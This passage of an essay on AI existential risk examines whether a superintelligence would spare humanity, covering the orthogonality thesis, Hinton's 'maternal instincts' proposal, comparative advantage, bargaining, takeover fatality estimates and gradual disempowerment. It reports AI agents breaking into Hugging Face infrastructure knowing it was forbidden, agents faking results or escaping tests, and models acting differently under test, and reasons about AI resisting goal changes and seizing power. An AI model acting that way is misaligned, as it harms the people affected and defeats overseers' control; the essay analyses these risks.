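Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. That is rare, but a company that ran a million such tasks a day would have about 43 break-ins daily at the same rate. The rate doesn't measure how often a model attacks when it has the chance, because many of the runs may never have offered one. The difference was large in the Hugging Face attack, where fewer than 4% of the agents OpenAI launched took part, but nearly all of those on the message board at the time did.

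Safeguards also make a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with the instructions and software its customers use. Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment from Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as "low". This is a developer's judgement of its own product and covers only one current model, so it is weak evidence about a superintelligence.

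We can't tell from incident counts how common the behaviour is either. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, only 24% of which came with a full explanation of the cause. Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported, or how many billions of ordinary tasks agents completed without trouble.

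### From hacking to ruling

There is now a good deal of evidence that AI systems sometimes act against their makers' wishes. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls its own models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A bad configuration can explain why an agent was able to attack, but not why it did so knowing that the attack was not allowed.

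Taking over the world would require far more ability than these agents had. They ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and most of those on the message board stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside the experiment shut them down. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents noted that their access no longer worked and waited. An attack that ended this way gives little support to Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone.

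It is harder to tell what the agents would have done with more ability. None of them is known to have sought power over people. They may have had no use for it, but an agent that would gain from a takeover might also hold back because it could fail. A harmless system and a dangerous one would therefore behave alike while both were too weak to succeed.

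## Would greater intelligence make an AI kinder?

Many people hope that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be morally better, and so wouldn't want to harm anyone even if it could get away with it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke rules they understood, but on this view that was because they weren't wise enough.

The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh argued in an October 2026 essay for Arab News that intelligence at its highest might favour cooperation and the reduction of suffering. Like LeCun and Zador, he thinks a machine needn't share the human desire for dominance. As evidence, he says that the most intelligent people one meets also tend to be among the kindest.

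Rafizadeh adds that his definition of intelligence is unusual. If intelligence includes seeing other people's point of view and disliking needless suffering, it is no surprise that intelligent people are kind. But AI companies mostly train their models to write code, solve problems and finish tasks, and a machine could be superhuman at all of that without being intelligent in his sense. He says that nobody knows what intelligence at that level would be like and that catastrophe remains possible, but he objects to treating catastrophe as the default.

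His essay contains two separate arguments. One is that domination is inefficient, so a very intelligent mind would get better results by cooperating. That could be true whatever the mind wanted, but only while people had something to offer it or some way to hurt it. The other is that a very intelligent mind would come to want better things. Özkural (2014) similarly argues in *Godseed* that greater intelligence helps an agent understand the world, including ethics, and therefore form better goals. But understanding ethics doesn't always improve a person's goals, since a fraudster may know exactly how much misery he is about to cause.

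### Can reason change what you want?

Chalmers traces this disagreement to two eighteenth-century philosophers, David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought you can use reason to work out how to get what you want, but not to decide what you ultimately want. You may stop wanting to eat a mushroom when you learn that it is poisonous, but only because you already wanted to live. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If he was right, and if more intelligent beings are also more rational, an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion".

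Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He points out that Kant's kind of rationality may have morality built into it, in which case a machine could be brilliant at engineering without being rational in Kant's sense. If Kant is right that reason can correct goals, AI could also be harder to control, because a later system might reject the values its makers gave it.

According to the mathematician Olle Häggström in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), moral truth would protect us from a superintelligent AI only if three claims all hold. Objective moral truths must exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them (a form of moral cognitivism), and discovering them must compel the agent to act on them (a form of moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".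 Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each claim a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all three together only a 22% chance.

Everyday experience seems to count against the third. Many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. A defender can reply that these people do have some desire to give, but other desires outweigh it. If so, a machine's moral beliefs would offer little protection if it also had a strong conflicting goal.

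### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known argument against relying on a machine's wisdom is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom presents in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a mind of almost any ability could, in principle, want almost anything. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position along one axis doesn't limit its position along the other.

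He argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis fits well with Hume's view but, according to Bostrom, doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs, or work so differently from a person that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

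Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and would presumably schedule painful procedures for Tuesdays. Similarly, a machine that wanted to cover the world in paperclips might be able to do it, even if we could call that goal irrational.

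An intelligent machine could presumably rewrite its own goals, but it would usually have a reason not to. Häggström imagines an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and switching would mean fewer of them, so it doesn't switch. Similarly, few parents would take a pill that made them stop loving their children, even if they knew they would be perfectly content afterwards.

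There are exceptions here too. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. In return, it offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees because this will result in more paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might make itself value keeping its promises, and let others verify the change, because otherwise nobody would make deals with it. So a machine could acquire something like honesty without any moral insight, but only if it needed others' trust.

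Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular. It assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal, which a believer in the Moral Realism Tall Order would deny.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people often use it to support much stronger claims. One is that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly superintelligence. Another is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so a superintelligence would be like a random draw from an enormous range of possible minds, very few of which would tolerate us.

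Even if a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal, we can't conclude from this that it would probably be kind or probably be cruel. A skilled surgeon could want to murder patients, but to estimate how many do, you would look at how people become surgeons and what happens to the ones who harm patients. With AI, you would have to look at how developers train it. Bostrom notes that his thesis concerns logical possibility, and that it doesn't make any particular goal easy to build into a machine.

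The essay gives several reasons why intelligence and decent goals might go together in practice. Nearly all developers want an AI that is compatible with human life, and giving it suitable goals may be no harder than giving it any others. It may also be impossible to understand social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That seems less obvious now that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

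However, if the thesis is true, a superintelligence would not have to be kind. Its kindness would have to come from something other than intelligence, and we can't assume that people will succeed in making it kind.

Häggström, crediting the researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a mind that revises its goals as moving through a landscape of possible goals until it settles somewhere. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, while every mind would end up in the same place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There might also be a limited number of places to settle, with a mind's starting goals determining which one it reaches. Developers would then not need to get a machine's goals exactly right, as long as its starting goals led to a good place. Nobody has shown that such resting places exist.

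### Does the takeover argument use two kinds of intelligence?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon claim that the standard argument for AI catastrophe contains a mistake. The first premise, as they reconstruct it, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only because they think "intelligence" means something different in each.

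The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. A machine with only that kind of intelligence might not be much of a threat. Programs that play the board game Go already beat the best human players but, like chess computers, have no information about anything beyond the board. Such a program would have to operate outside the game to threaten humanity.

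Müller and Cannon think the ability to step back and see a wider picture belongs to general intelligence, the kind people have. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. People who can step back in this way can also ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a Go program would work out that killing everybody would improve its chances of winning, but never that some things matter more than winning at Go.

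Häggström replies that the program could have both thoughts but wouldn't have to believe both. A more intelligent mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes rejecting what is false. If "matters more" means "matters more to me", a program that cares only about Go would be wrong to believe that anything matters more than winning. If it means something else, such as "matters more according to the Ten Commandments", the program could agree that killing everyone breaks them and still not care.

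This reply works if values depend on an agent's goals, but that is part of what they disagree about. Häggström concedes that it fails if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine might see what is right and feel no motivation to do it, but they answer that anyone predicting catastrophe would have to defend this extra assumption.

I don't think they need to defend much of it.

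The argument's conclusion is only that superintelligent AI poses a risk, so it is enough that a machine might reflect on its goals and keep them. Müller and Cannon's evidence that a machine would improve its goals is that people sometimes revise theirs on ethical grounds. People do, but they start with many conflicting values, such as loyalty and honesty, and can weigh one against another. Reasoning has also led some people to cruel ideologies.

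The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that, at least in today's systems, the ability to see a wider picture can develop much further than the willingness to act on ethical reasons. The agents went far outside their assigned task and mostly carried on even when they recognised that they were breaking the rules.

Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They also say that their own argument might be wrong.

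### What if the moral truth isn't about us?

Optimists think a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and follow it. In *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press), the philosopher Tim Mulgan points out that even if they are right, this might not be good for people.

Mulgan notes that every rational agent wants knowledge, since it helps with almost any goal. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe fully might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value, which might transform what they want. They might not then be friendly to us, although we tend to assume they would be, as many religions expect of anyone who is truly wise. They might find a God to whom humans are irrelevant, and reluctantly set us aside for some higher purpose.

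Häggström recounts a less religious example from Bostrom. If the true morality is to create as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence that followed it would convert all the matter it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are nowhere near that efficient, so it would replace us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies would become hedonium. This would give up only a tiny percentage of the possible pleasure, but a machine strictly committed to maximising pleasure would have no reason to agree.

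Mulgan argues that trying to make AI friendly could leave us worse off than not trying. He thinks a machine could look after us reliably only if it understood first-hand what it is like to have pleasant or distressing experiences and goals that can fail. It would therefore have to be a rational agent, and if Kant was right, the values of rational agents would converge. A narrow-minded machine that was merely very good at getting what it wanted might never look for a cosmic purpose.

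This argument is a long chain of speculation, and most moral theories that people take seriously give some weight to any creature that can suffer. But that doesn't guarantee our survival. Anyone who expects a wiser mind to protect humanity has to assume that we are already right about how much we matter.

### A machine that doesn't put itself first

A more modest hope is that a superintelligence wouldn't rank its own survival as the highest value. Bostrom agrees that a machine might not value survival for its own sake, and a program that can copy itself might not care which copy continues. But it would still care about its goal, and he considers keeping one's goals a more fundamental motive than staying alive. Such a machine might let you delete it if another copy could carry on its work, but still resist any attempt to change its goal.

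A machine that doesn't care about its own survival therefore has one less reason to come into conflict with people, but the other reasons remain. It would be much safer if it also valued people's survival as an end in itself, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to aim for that.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton doesn't expect intelligence to produce kindness. In September 2026 he said of today's AI systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He thinks any smart AI agent will quickly acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control.

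At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He said that a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and added, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). In Toronto in April 2026, he said that AI systems should care more about us than about themselves, and that only caring ones could protect us from rogue ones. He called this "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*).

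The proposal needs the care to last after the machine becomes able to rewrite itself. Hinton expects that it mostly would, because a caring machine wouldn't want us to die and so wouldn't want to lose the maternal instinct that keeps us alive. Häggström's AI stays devoted to paperclips for the same reason, and if the orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligence can be devoted to people just as easily. But a machine would protect a slightly wrong version of care as firmly as the right one. The idea that reason corrects goals sounds more hopeful, but it threatens Hinton's plan because the machine might reason its way out of caring.

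Developers would also have to know how to instil the care. Researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence put human safety first, as IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that evolution put enormous effort into maternal instincts, and that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. Developers would have to achieve something comparable in far less time. They would also have to improve on it, because a mother may favour her own child over everyone else's. An AI that favoured its users or makers in this way could be very dangerous to other people.

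The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. TechCentral.ie adds that machines could at best simulate caring, and that the simulation might not last once incentives changed. If a machine always behaved as a caring mother would, people would be safe whether or not it felt anything. But that would be hard to verify, because models can behave differently if they suspect a test. Critics also regard maternal instinct as something of a myth, because mothers' responses to their babies vary widely.

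Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, rejects his picture of AI as a mother and humanity as her baby. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and a baby has very little agency. It can wake its mother at night, but it has no say in where the family lives. A mother is also supposed to give up control as her child grows up, whereas Hinton's machines would want people to realise what one of his slides called their "full but rather limited potential".

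## Would a superintelligence have reason to leave people alive?

Even if a superintelligence didn't care about people, it might leave them alive. It might need few of the things people need, or it might depend on people. It might also gain more from trading with people than from killing them, or lose less by making a deal than by fighting a war.

### Different habitats

The software developer Željko Švedić argues that humans and computers have little to fight over because their habitats are so different. The biophysicist Gregory Stock makes a similar case in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* People live in a thin, wet film on the Earth's surface, while computers work best in a cold vacuum and are damaged by water. AI would therefore prefer space, which has far more room and energy.

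But a creature can use resources from places where it doesn't live. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people live near the surface of the Earth but dig enormous pit mines because they want things made of metal. A superintelligence might likewise want Earth's metals or sunlight without wanting to live here. It would also start here, among factories and power stations that people had already built.

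A better reason for hope is that leaving people alive would take very little of the Sun's energy. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost none of that energy. Human bodies need even less. Each uses about 100 watts, so eight billion of them use 800 gigawatts, less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

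Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI would need a reason to give up even the 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light that reach Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's roughly $170 billion is $77. He could give you $77 without noticing, but he won't do it just because he is rich. Similarly, an AI that gave human life no weight would gain slightly by collecting Earth's share of the sunlight and lose nothing it cared about.

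This is a good reply to anyone who argues only from the size of the solar system. Size still matters if the AI has some other reason to spare people, because even a very weak reason might be enough when sparing them takes such a small share of the available resources.

Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would settle for a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the sunlight alone. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Companies keep the systems that work hard at difficult problems. And if there were many superintelligences, one with unlimited ambitions could take the sunlight unless the others stopped it.

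Švedić warns that people could create a motive for conflict by trying to control the machines. That is plausible, but people could be a threat even if they left an existing AI alone. One reason, mentioned in *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that they might create other AIs. A superintelligence could see a future rival as a much bigger problem than a little lost sunlight. Giving up control would also leave people less protected if the AI had some other reason to harm them.

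### Machines that need people

Today's AI would not outlast us for long, because people supply and maintain the electricity, cooling, specialised chips and networks it needs. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an opinion piece from September 2026, suggests that a genuine superintelligence would understand that destroying its own support system was self-defeating. It might also be cautious because it knew the physical world only second-hand, through text, video and sound.

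The article claims this only for "the foreseeable future". It describes a greater concern about less intelligent systems with narrow objectives and access to critical infrastructure, which might do great harm out of ignorance.

Stock thinks people are too useful to kill. He imagines a fairly dim AI that plans to make people its servants. It would get them to build more power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths, carry devices that monitor them, and hand it control of their weapons, while believing it was all their own idea. He points out that people are already doing these things and that they are "pretty cheap too".

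However, an AI that needed workers would still have no use for most of the world's population. It would need only the people who run the mines, factories and power stations, and those who feed and look after them. Even these workers would be safe only until robots could do their jobs for less.

Stock doesn't expect AI to exterminate people, but he describes how an AI could do it. It would wait a hundred years while people handed over their transport, commerce and factories, and robots learned to do everything that people now do. By then, people would depend on the machines much more than the machines depended on them. Then one day the AI would turn itself off, and the world would go dark.

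*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this kind of dependence mathematically. Its AI systems belong to lineages, such as all the copies of one company's model, and the lineages that multiply fastest become the most common. The systems don't reason about people. In each cycle of training and release, an AI instance either puts all its resources into producing more instances or devotes a fraction c of them to something that helps people.

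Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times. But each cycle has a probability p of a disaster that hits the whole lineage at once, such as a failure of shared hardware. After a disaster, people repair some of the instances, favouring those that have helped them. A lineage in which some instances help can therefore do better in the long run than one that never helps, which may grow fastest for a long time and then lose almost everything in one disaster.

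If people offer repairs but no other reward, natural selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

Here s is the chance that people repair a helpful instance after a disaster, and 1 − s is the chance that they repair an unhelpful one by mistake. The AI's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of people's ability to repair it, is h. A result below zero means no helpful behaviour, and a result above one means that all behaviour is helpful. Suppose disasters strike in 2% of cycles and helping costs 5% of an instance's resources:

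| Accuracy of human repairs (s) | AI's ability to repair itself (h) | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 3% |
| 100% | 0.41 or more | 0% |

The incentive can disappear before the AI is fully independent. In this example, it disappears once the AI can repair itself about two-fifths as well as people can, even if people never make a mistake. More copies of the AI can also weaken the incentive, because people have to divide limited repair work among them. Too few people may check which systems deserve repair, because checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefits.

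Some helpful behaviour might not be enough for people to survive either. In the model, helpful AI activity adds to human population growth and unhelpful activity reduces it. If the two effects are equally strong, AI benefits people overall only when more than half of its activity is helpful. Even at the 40% in the top row, AI would do more harm than good, and the harm would increase as AI became more abundant.

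AI's complete dependence on people would still prevent human extinction in this model. If AI can't repair itself, disasters that kill people also shrink the AI population, because fewer people are left to make repairs. AI then stops doing much harm before the last people die. Lo and Zhao find that the human population can fall to zero once AI can keep growing without human help.

These results depend on the strong assumption that AI activity harms people unless it is helpful, and the numbers in the table are only illustrative. But the model shows that AI can need people without having any reason to treat them well. A superintelligence that planned ahead might be more dangerous than these blind lineages, because it could help people for as long as it needed them while it worked to become independent. Companies will probably contribute to that independence, since a data centre that needs fewer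 technicians is cheaper to run.

### What human work would be worth

People might have something to sell even if the machines could manage without them. The economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. If the person cooks and swaps each meal for five reports, both are better off.

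Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* uses the principle of comparative advantage to argue that people will still have a place in an economy full of AI. People are short of time and AI is short of computing power, and these limits differ enough to leave some work for people.

But people can gain from trade and still starve. If a machine-hour costs a dollar and does the work of 100 human hours, nobody has a reason to pay more than one cent for an hour of human work. A person would earn at most ten cents for a ten-hour day. A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, which would cost 24 cents at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains. Machines might make farming cheaper, but food would still require land and energy, and people would have to outbid the machines for both.

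Wages would be higher if computing power were scarce. If a machine-hour cost $1,000, a human hour could be worth up to $10. But a price that high would encourage everyone to build more machines, which would lower the price and use more energy. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* adds that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person, so hiring people might not be worthwhile at any wage.

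Even today, being able to trade doesn't guarantee people enough to eat. In a discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one participant notes that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet. Some human work might keep its value because customers want a person to do it, as with sport, entertainment and companionship. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares this to horses, which people still keep for fun, though in far smaller numbers than before the car. People who owned land or machines could also live on the income from them, as long as the AI respected their property.

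Yudkowsky objects to the trade argument on the grounds that Ricardo compared trading with not trading and left out stealing. Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that both sides go on existing. When cars arrived, a horse could cost more to feed than its work was worth, and its owner could send it to a glue factory. Europeans who came to America often wanted the land more than they wanted to trade with the people living there. An AI able to take whatever it wanted would compare the value of human work with what it could make from the land and energy that keep people alive.

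In *Comparative advantage and AI*, one participant replies that trade usually fails because the two sides can't coordinate, not because one is more powerful. People could make a deal with a superintelligence, which they can't do with mosquitoes. That difference is real, but another participant points out that we might wipe out mosquitoes even if we could trade with them. Killing people could be quicker and take fewer resources than organising them.

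### Deals instead of war

People would have more to bargain with if they could make an AI lose something by attacking them. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of winning a war over everything that people and machines own, and the war would destroy a fifth of it. Fighting would give the AI 72% of the original total on average (90% of the remaining 80%) and people 8%. Any deal that gives the AI more than 72% and people more than 8% is better for both sides than war.

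Now suppose the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning and the war would destroy only a thousandth of the total. It can expect to get 99.8% by fighting, so it should be willing to leave people no more than 0.2%. But 0.2% of the Sun's output is more than four million times what Earth receives. Even a small threat might therefore be enough for people to secure a future, though they would have to remain a threat for as long as they want the deal to last.

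Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, criticises Cappelen and colleagues for not showing how a conflict with AI would lead to humanity's destruction. Nation-states also plan for the long term, favour some people over others and get into conflicts, but nobody would conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. You would also want to know how they might do it, for instance with nuclear weapons and leaders willing to use them. Like Thorstad, Svarc doesn't think instrumental convergence provides this explanation for AI, because an AI could want some power without wanting enough of it to destroy humanity.

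Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, but they point out that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only if both sides are roughly equal in power. People might have no way to deter a superintelligence. They add that, over thousands of years, nation-states also pose a serious risk of causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

Bargaining fails for the same reason as deterrence. An AI that can win without risk or loss has nothing to gain from a deal. Even before an AI is that strong, a deal may not hold, because an AI that gets stronger every year might accept it now and break it once it would lose less in a war. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack early, and an AI that expected that attack would have a reason to attack first.

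Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose escaping this trap by giving AI systems legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. At present, the law doesn't protect anything an AI has, so it might have little to lose by fighting. With rights, it could make many small trades over the years, which a war would end.

Goldstein is also one of the philosophers behind the survival stories. In their reply to Svarc, these philosophers imagine AI systems whose owners constantly destroy and replace them and take whatever they produce. They argue that if such systems wanted power or survival, they would be more likely to cause a catastrophe than systems that people treated well. This supports Švedić's warning about control. Lo and Zhao also find that harsh penalties can backfire when people are poor judges of AI behaviour, because the penalties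 favour systems that fake compliance or evade the rules.

Legal rights for AI would help most with systems of roughly human ability, which could gain a lot from human customers and couldn't easily ignore a court. A superintelligence might gain nothing from trading with people and find human law easy to defy. People would have to set up the arrangement early and hope that the AI would still keep to it later.

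Having many AI systems could also help. Cappelen and colleagues compare a world with one superintelligence to a world with many. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being aligned. A single superintelligence would then give humanity a 20% chance of survival. With many, about a fifth would be aligned, and if all the systems bargained peacefully, the aligned ones could secure about a fifth of the resources and keep people alive. But the systems might fight instead, and the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill everyone before the others could stop them. The aligned ones could also be weaker bargainers if making a system safe made it less capable.

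### How many people would die in a takeover?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. He puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25%. Averaging over the possible outcomes, he expects about half of the people alive at the time of the takeover to die. He describes the estimates as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

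Carlsmith's original premises imply a 5.4% chance of takeover. Multiplying that by Greenblatt's figure gives about a 1.4% chance of extinction by this route. People who consider takeover likely would get a much higher number.

Greenblatt considers industrial growth the biggest danger. If AI systems had no motive to spare people, he thinks they would kill everyone as a by-product of expansion, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. He gives about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about an 80% chance that a slight motive would be enough. His final estimate is a 15% chance of extinction from industrial growth.

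Greenblatt adds about 5% for extinction during the takeover and 4% for an AI that wants to kill people or do something equally bad to them. An AI only a little more capable than humanity might have the strongest reason to kill during a takeover, since people could still launch missiles at it or build a rival. Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that coups often kill few people. Critics reply that the leader of a coup usually wants a population to rule, and an AI wouldn't need one.

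Greenblatt and Yudkowsky both think that an all-powerful AI with no motive to spare people would kill them, but they disagree about how likely such a motive is. Greenblatt gives two rather strange reasons for expecting one. Training might leave an AI with some concern for people, or someone else might reward it for keeping them alive. The reward could come from an alien civilisation the AI meets later, or from one it never meets, through what theorists call "acausal trade", in which each side does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same.

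In a later discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spare people at 35%. He gave a 75% chance that trade with unseen aliens would provide the motive, provided that the AI cared about such trades and nobody offered it more to do something else. If those conditions held and the two motives were independent, the chance that the AI would have at least one of them would be about 84%. Without the trade motive, it would be 35%. Nobody has any evidence of how such aliens would behave, so the 75% figure is little more than a guess. Another participant put the chance that an AI would care even a little, for any of these reasons, at no more than 10–15%.

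An AI that cared a little about people might not save them, either. One critic points out that a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI could slightly prefer that people live and still choose an extra galaxy over saving them.

Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of concern, in which an AI gives up a tiny share of its wealth for people no matter how rich it becomes. He thinks few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. That is probably true, but an AI would need to have picked up a similar scruple from its training. Developers who failed to align an AI completely might therefore still save lives by instilling that scruple.

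Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would be safe even if it were interested in people. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI that wanted fascinating minds could make far more interesting ones from the same matter and energy. If it valued us as relics, it might preserve our brains or keep a digital record of how our atoms used to be arranged. In the most plausible story they know in which people go on living, an AI sells its records of humanity to distant aliens, who run digital copies of people in something like a zoo.

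Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as survival. Greenblatt doesn't count people as dead if an AI copies their minds into a computer with their consent, or if they would consent after thinking it over. Many people would see that as dying, and one participant in the discussion suspects that many religious believers would prefer an ordinary death. People who kept their bodies might still lose almost everything else, since Greenblatt's survivors could include those whom an AI keeps in a shelter after it has boiled the oceans.

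## Could people survive and still lose control of their future?

The survivors in Greenblatt's shelter would be alive, but they wouldn't decide much. Similarly, a well-kept dog may eat better and live longer than a wild one, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it has puppies. So even if we could prove that a superintelligence would spare humanity, people might still lose control of their future.

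People could lose control of their future even if the AI were kind. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider an AI that runs the world and sincerely tries to maximise human welfare. An AI that maximised total welfare might prefer an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. One that maximised average welfare might want far fewer people, and could reduce their number by anything from birth control to killing. People disagree about how to weigh the number of lives against their quality, and they would have no way to change the AI's choice.

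### Losing control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize it. The paper starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. The other is that none of these systems can run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Companies need staff, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a tradition dies out if nobody passes it on.

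AI could weaken this second protection gradually, through decisions that are each sensible on their own. An employer might replace a worker with a cheaper machine, or a ministry might replace an analyst with a more accurate one. Each replacement leaves people with a little less work they could refuse to do. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI would also pursue the reward more effectively than people do.

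Most people influence what companies produce by spending their wages. If machines did nearly all the work, companies would have less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people get richer but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. Suppose the economy grew a hundredfold while the share that people control fell from 100% to 2%. They would be twice as rich but have almost no say in what the economy produced. If their share fell to 0.5%, they would be half as rich. Growiec and Prettner quote the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who imagine a "production web" of companies that operate without any people and no longer have to serve human values.

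Rentier states, which live on income such as oil money instead of taxing their citizens, often give those citizens little say in government. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Norway is a hopeful exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Rulers also depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army of obedient machines would remove that check.

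Culture depends on people too, since ideas spread when people adopt them and pass them on. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it usually doesn't last. AI systems could produce most of what people read and watch, keep them company, and pass ideas to one another without human involvement.

Losing control in one area can then lead to losing it in another. Whoever controls the money can influence laws, and a culture that admires AI makes it easier to hand over more control. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily give AI more and more power, and he doubts that humans would survive for long afterwards. Wang's warning against a "handover" seems to be about the same process.

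### Ownership, votes and AI advisers

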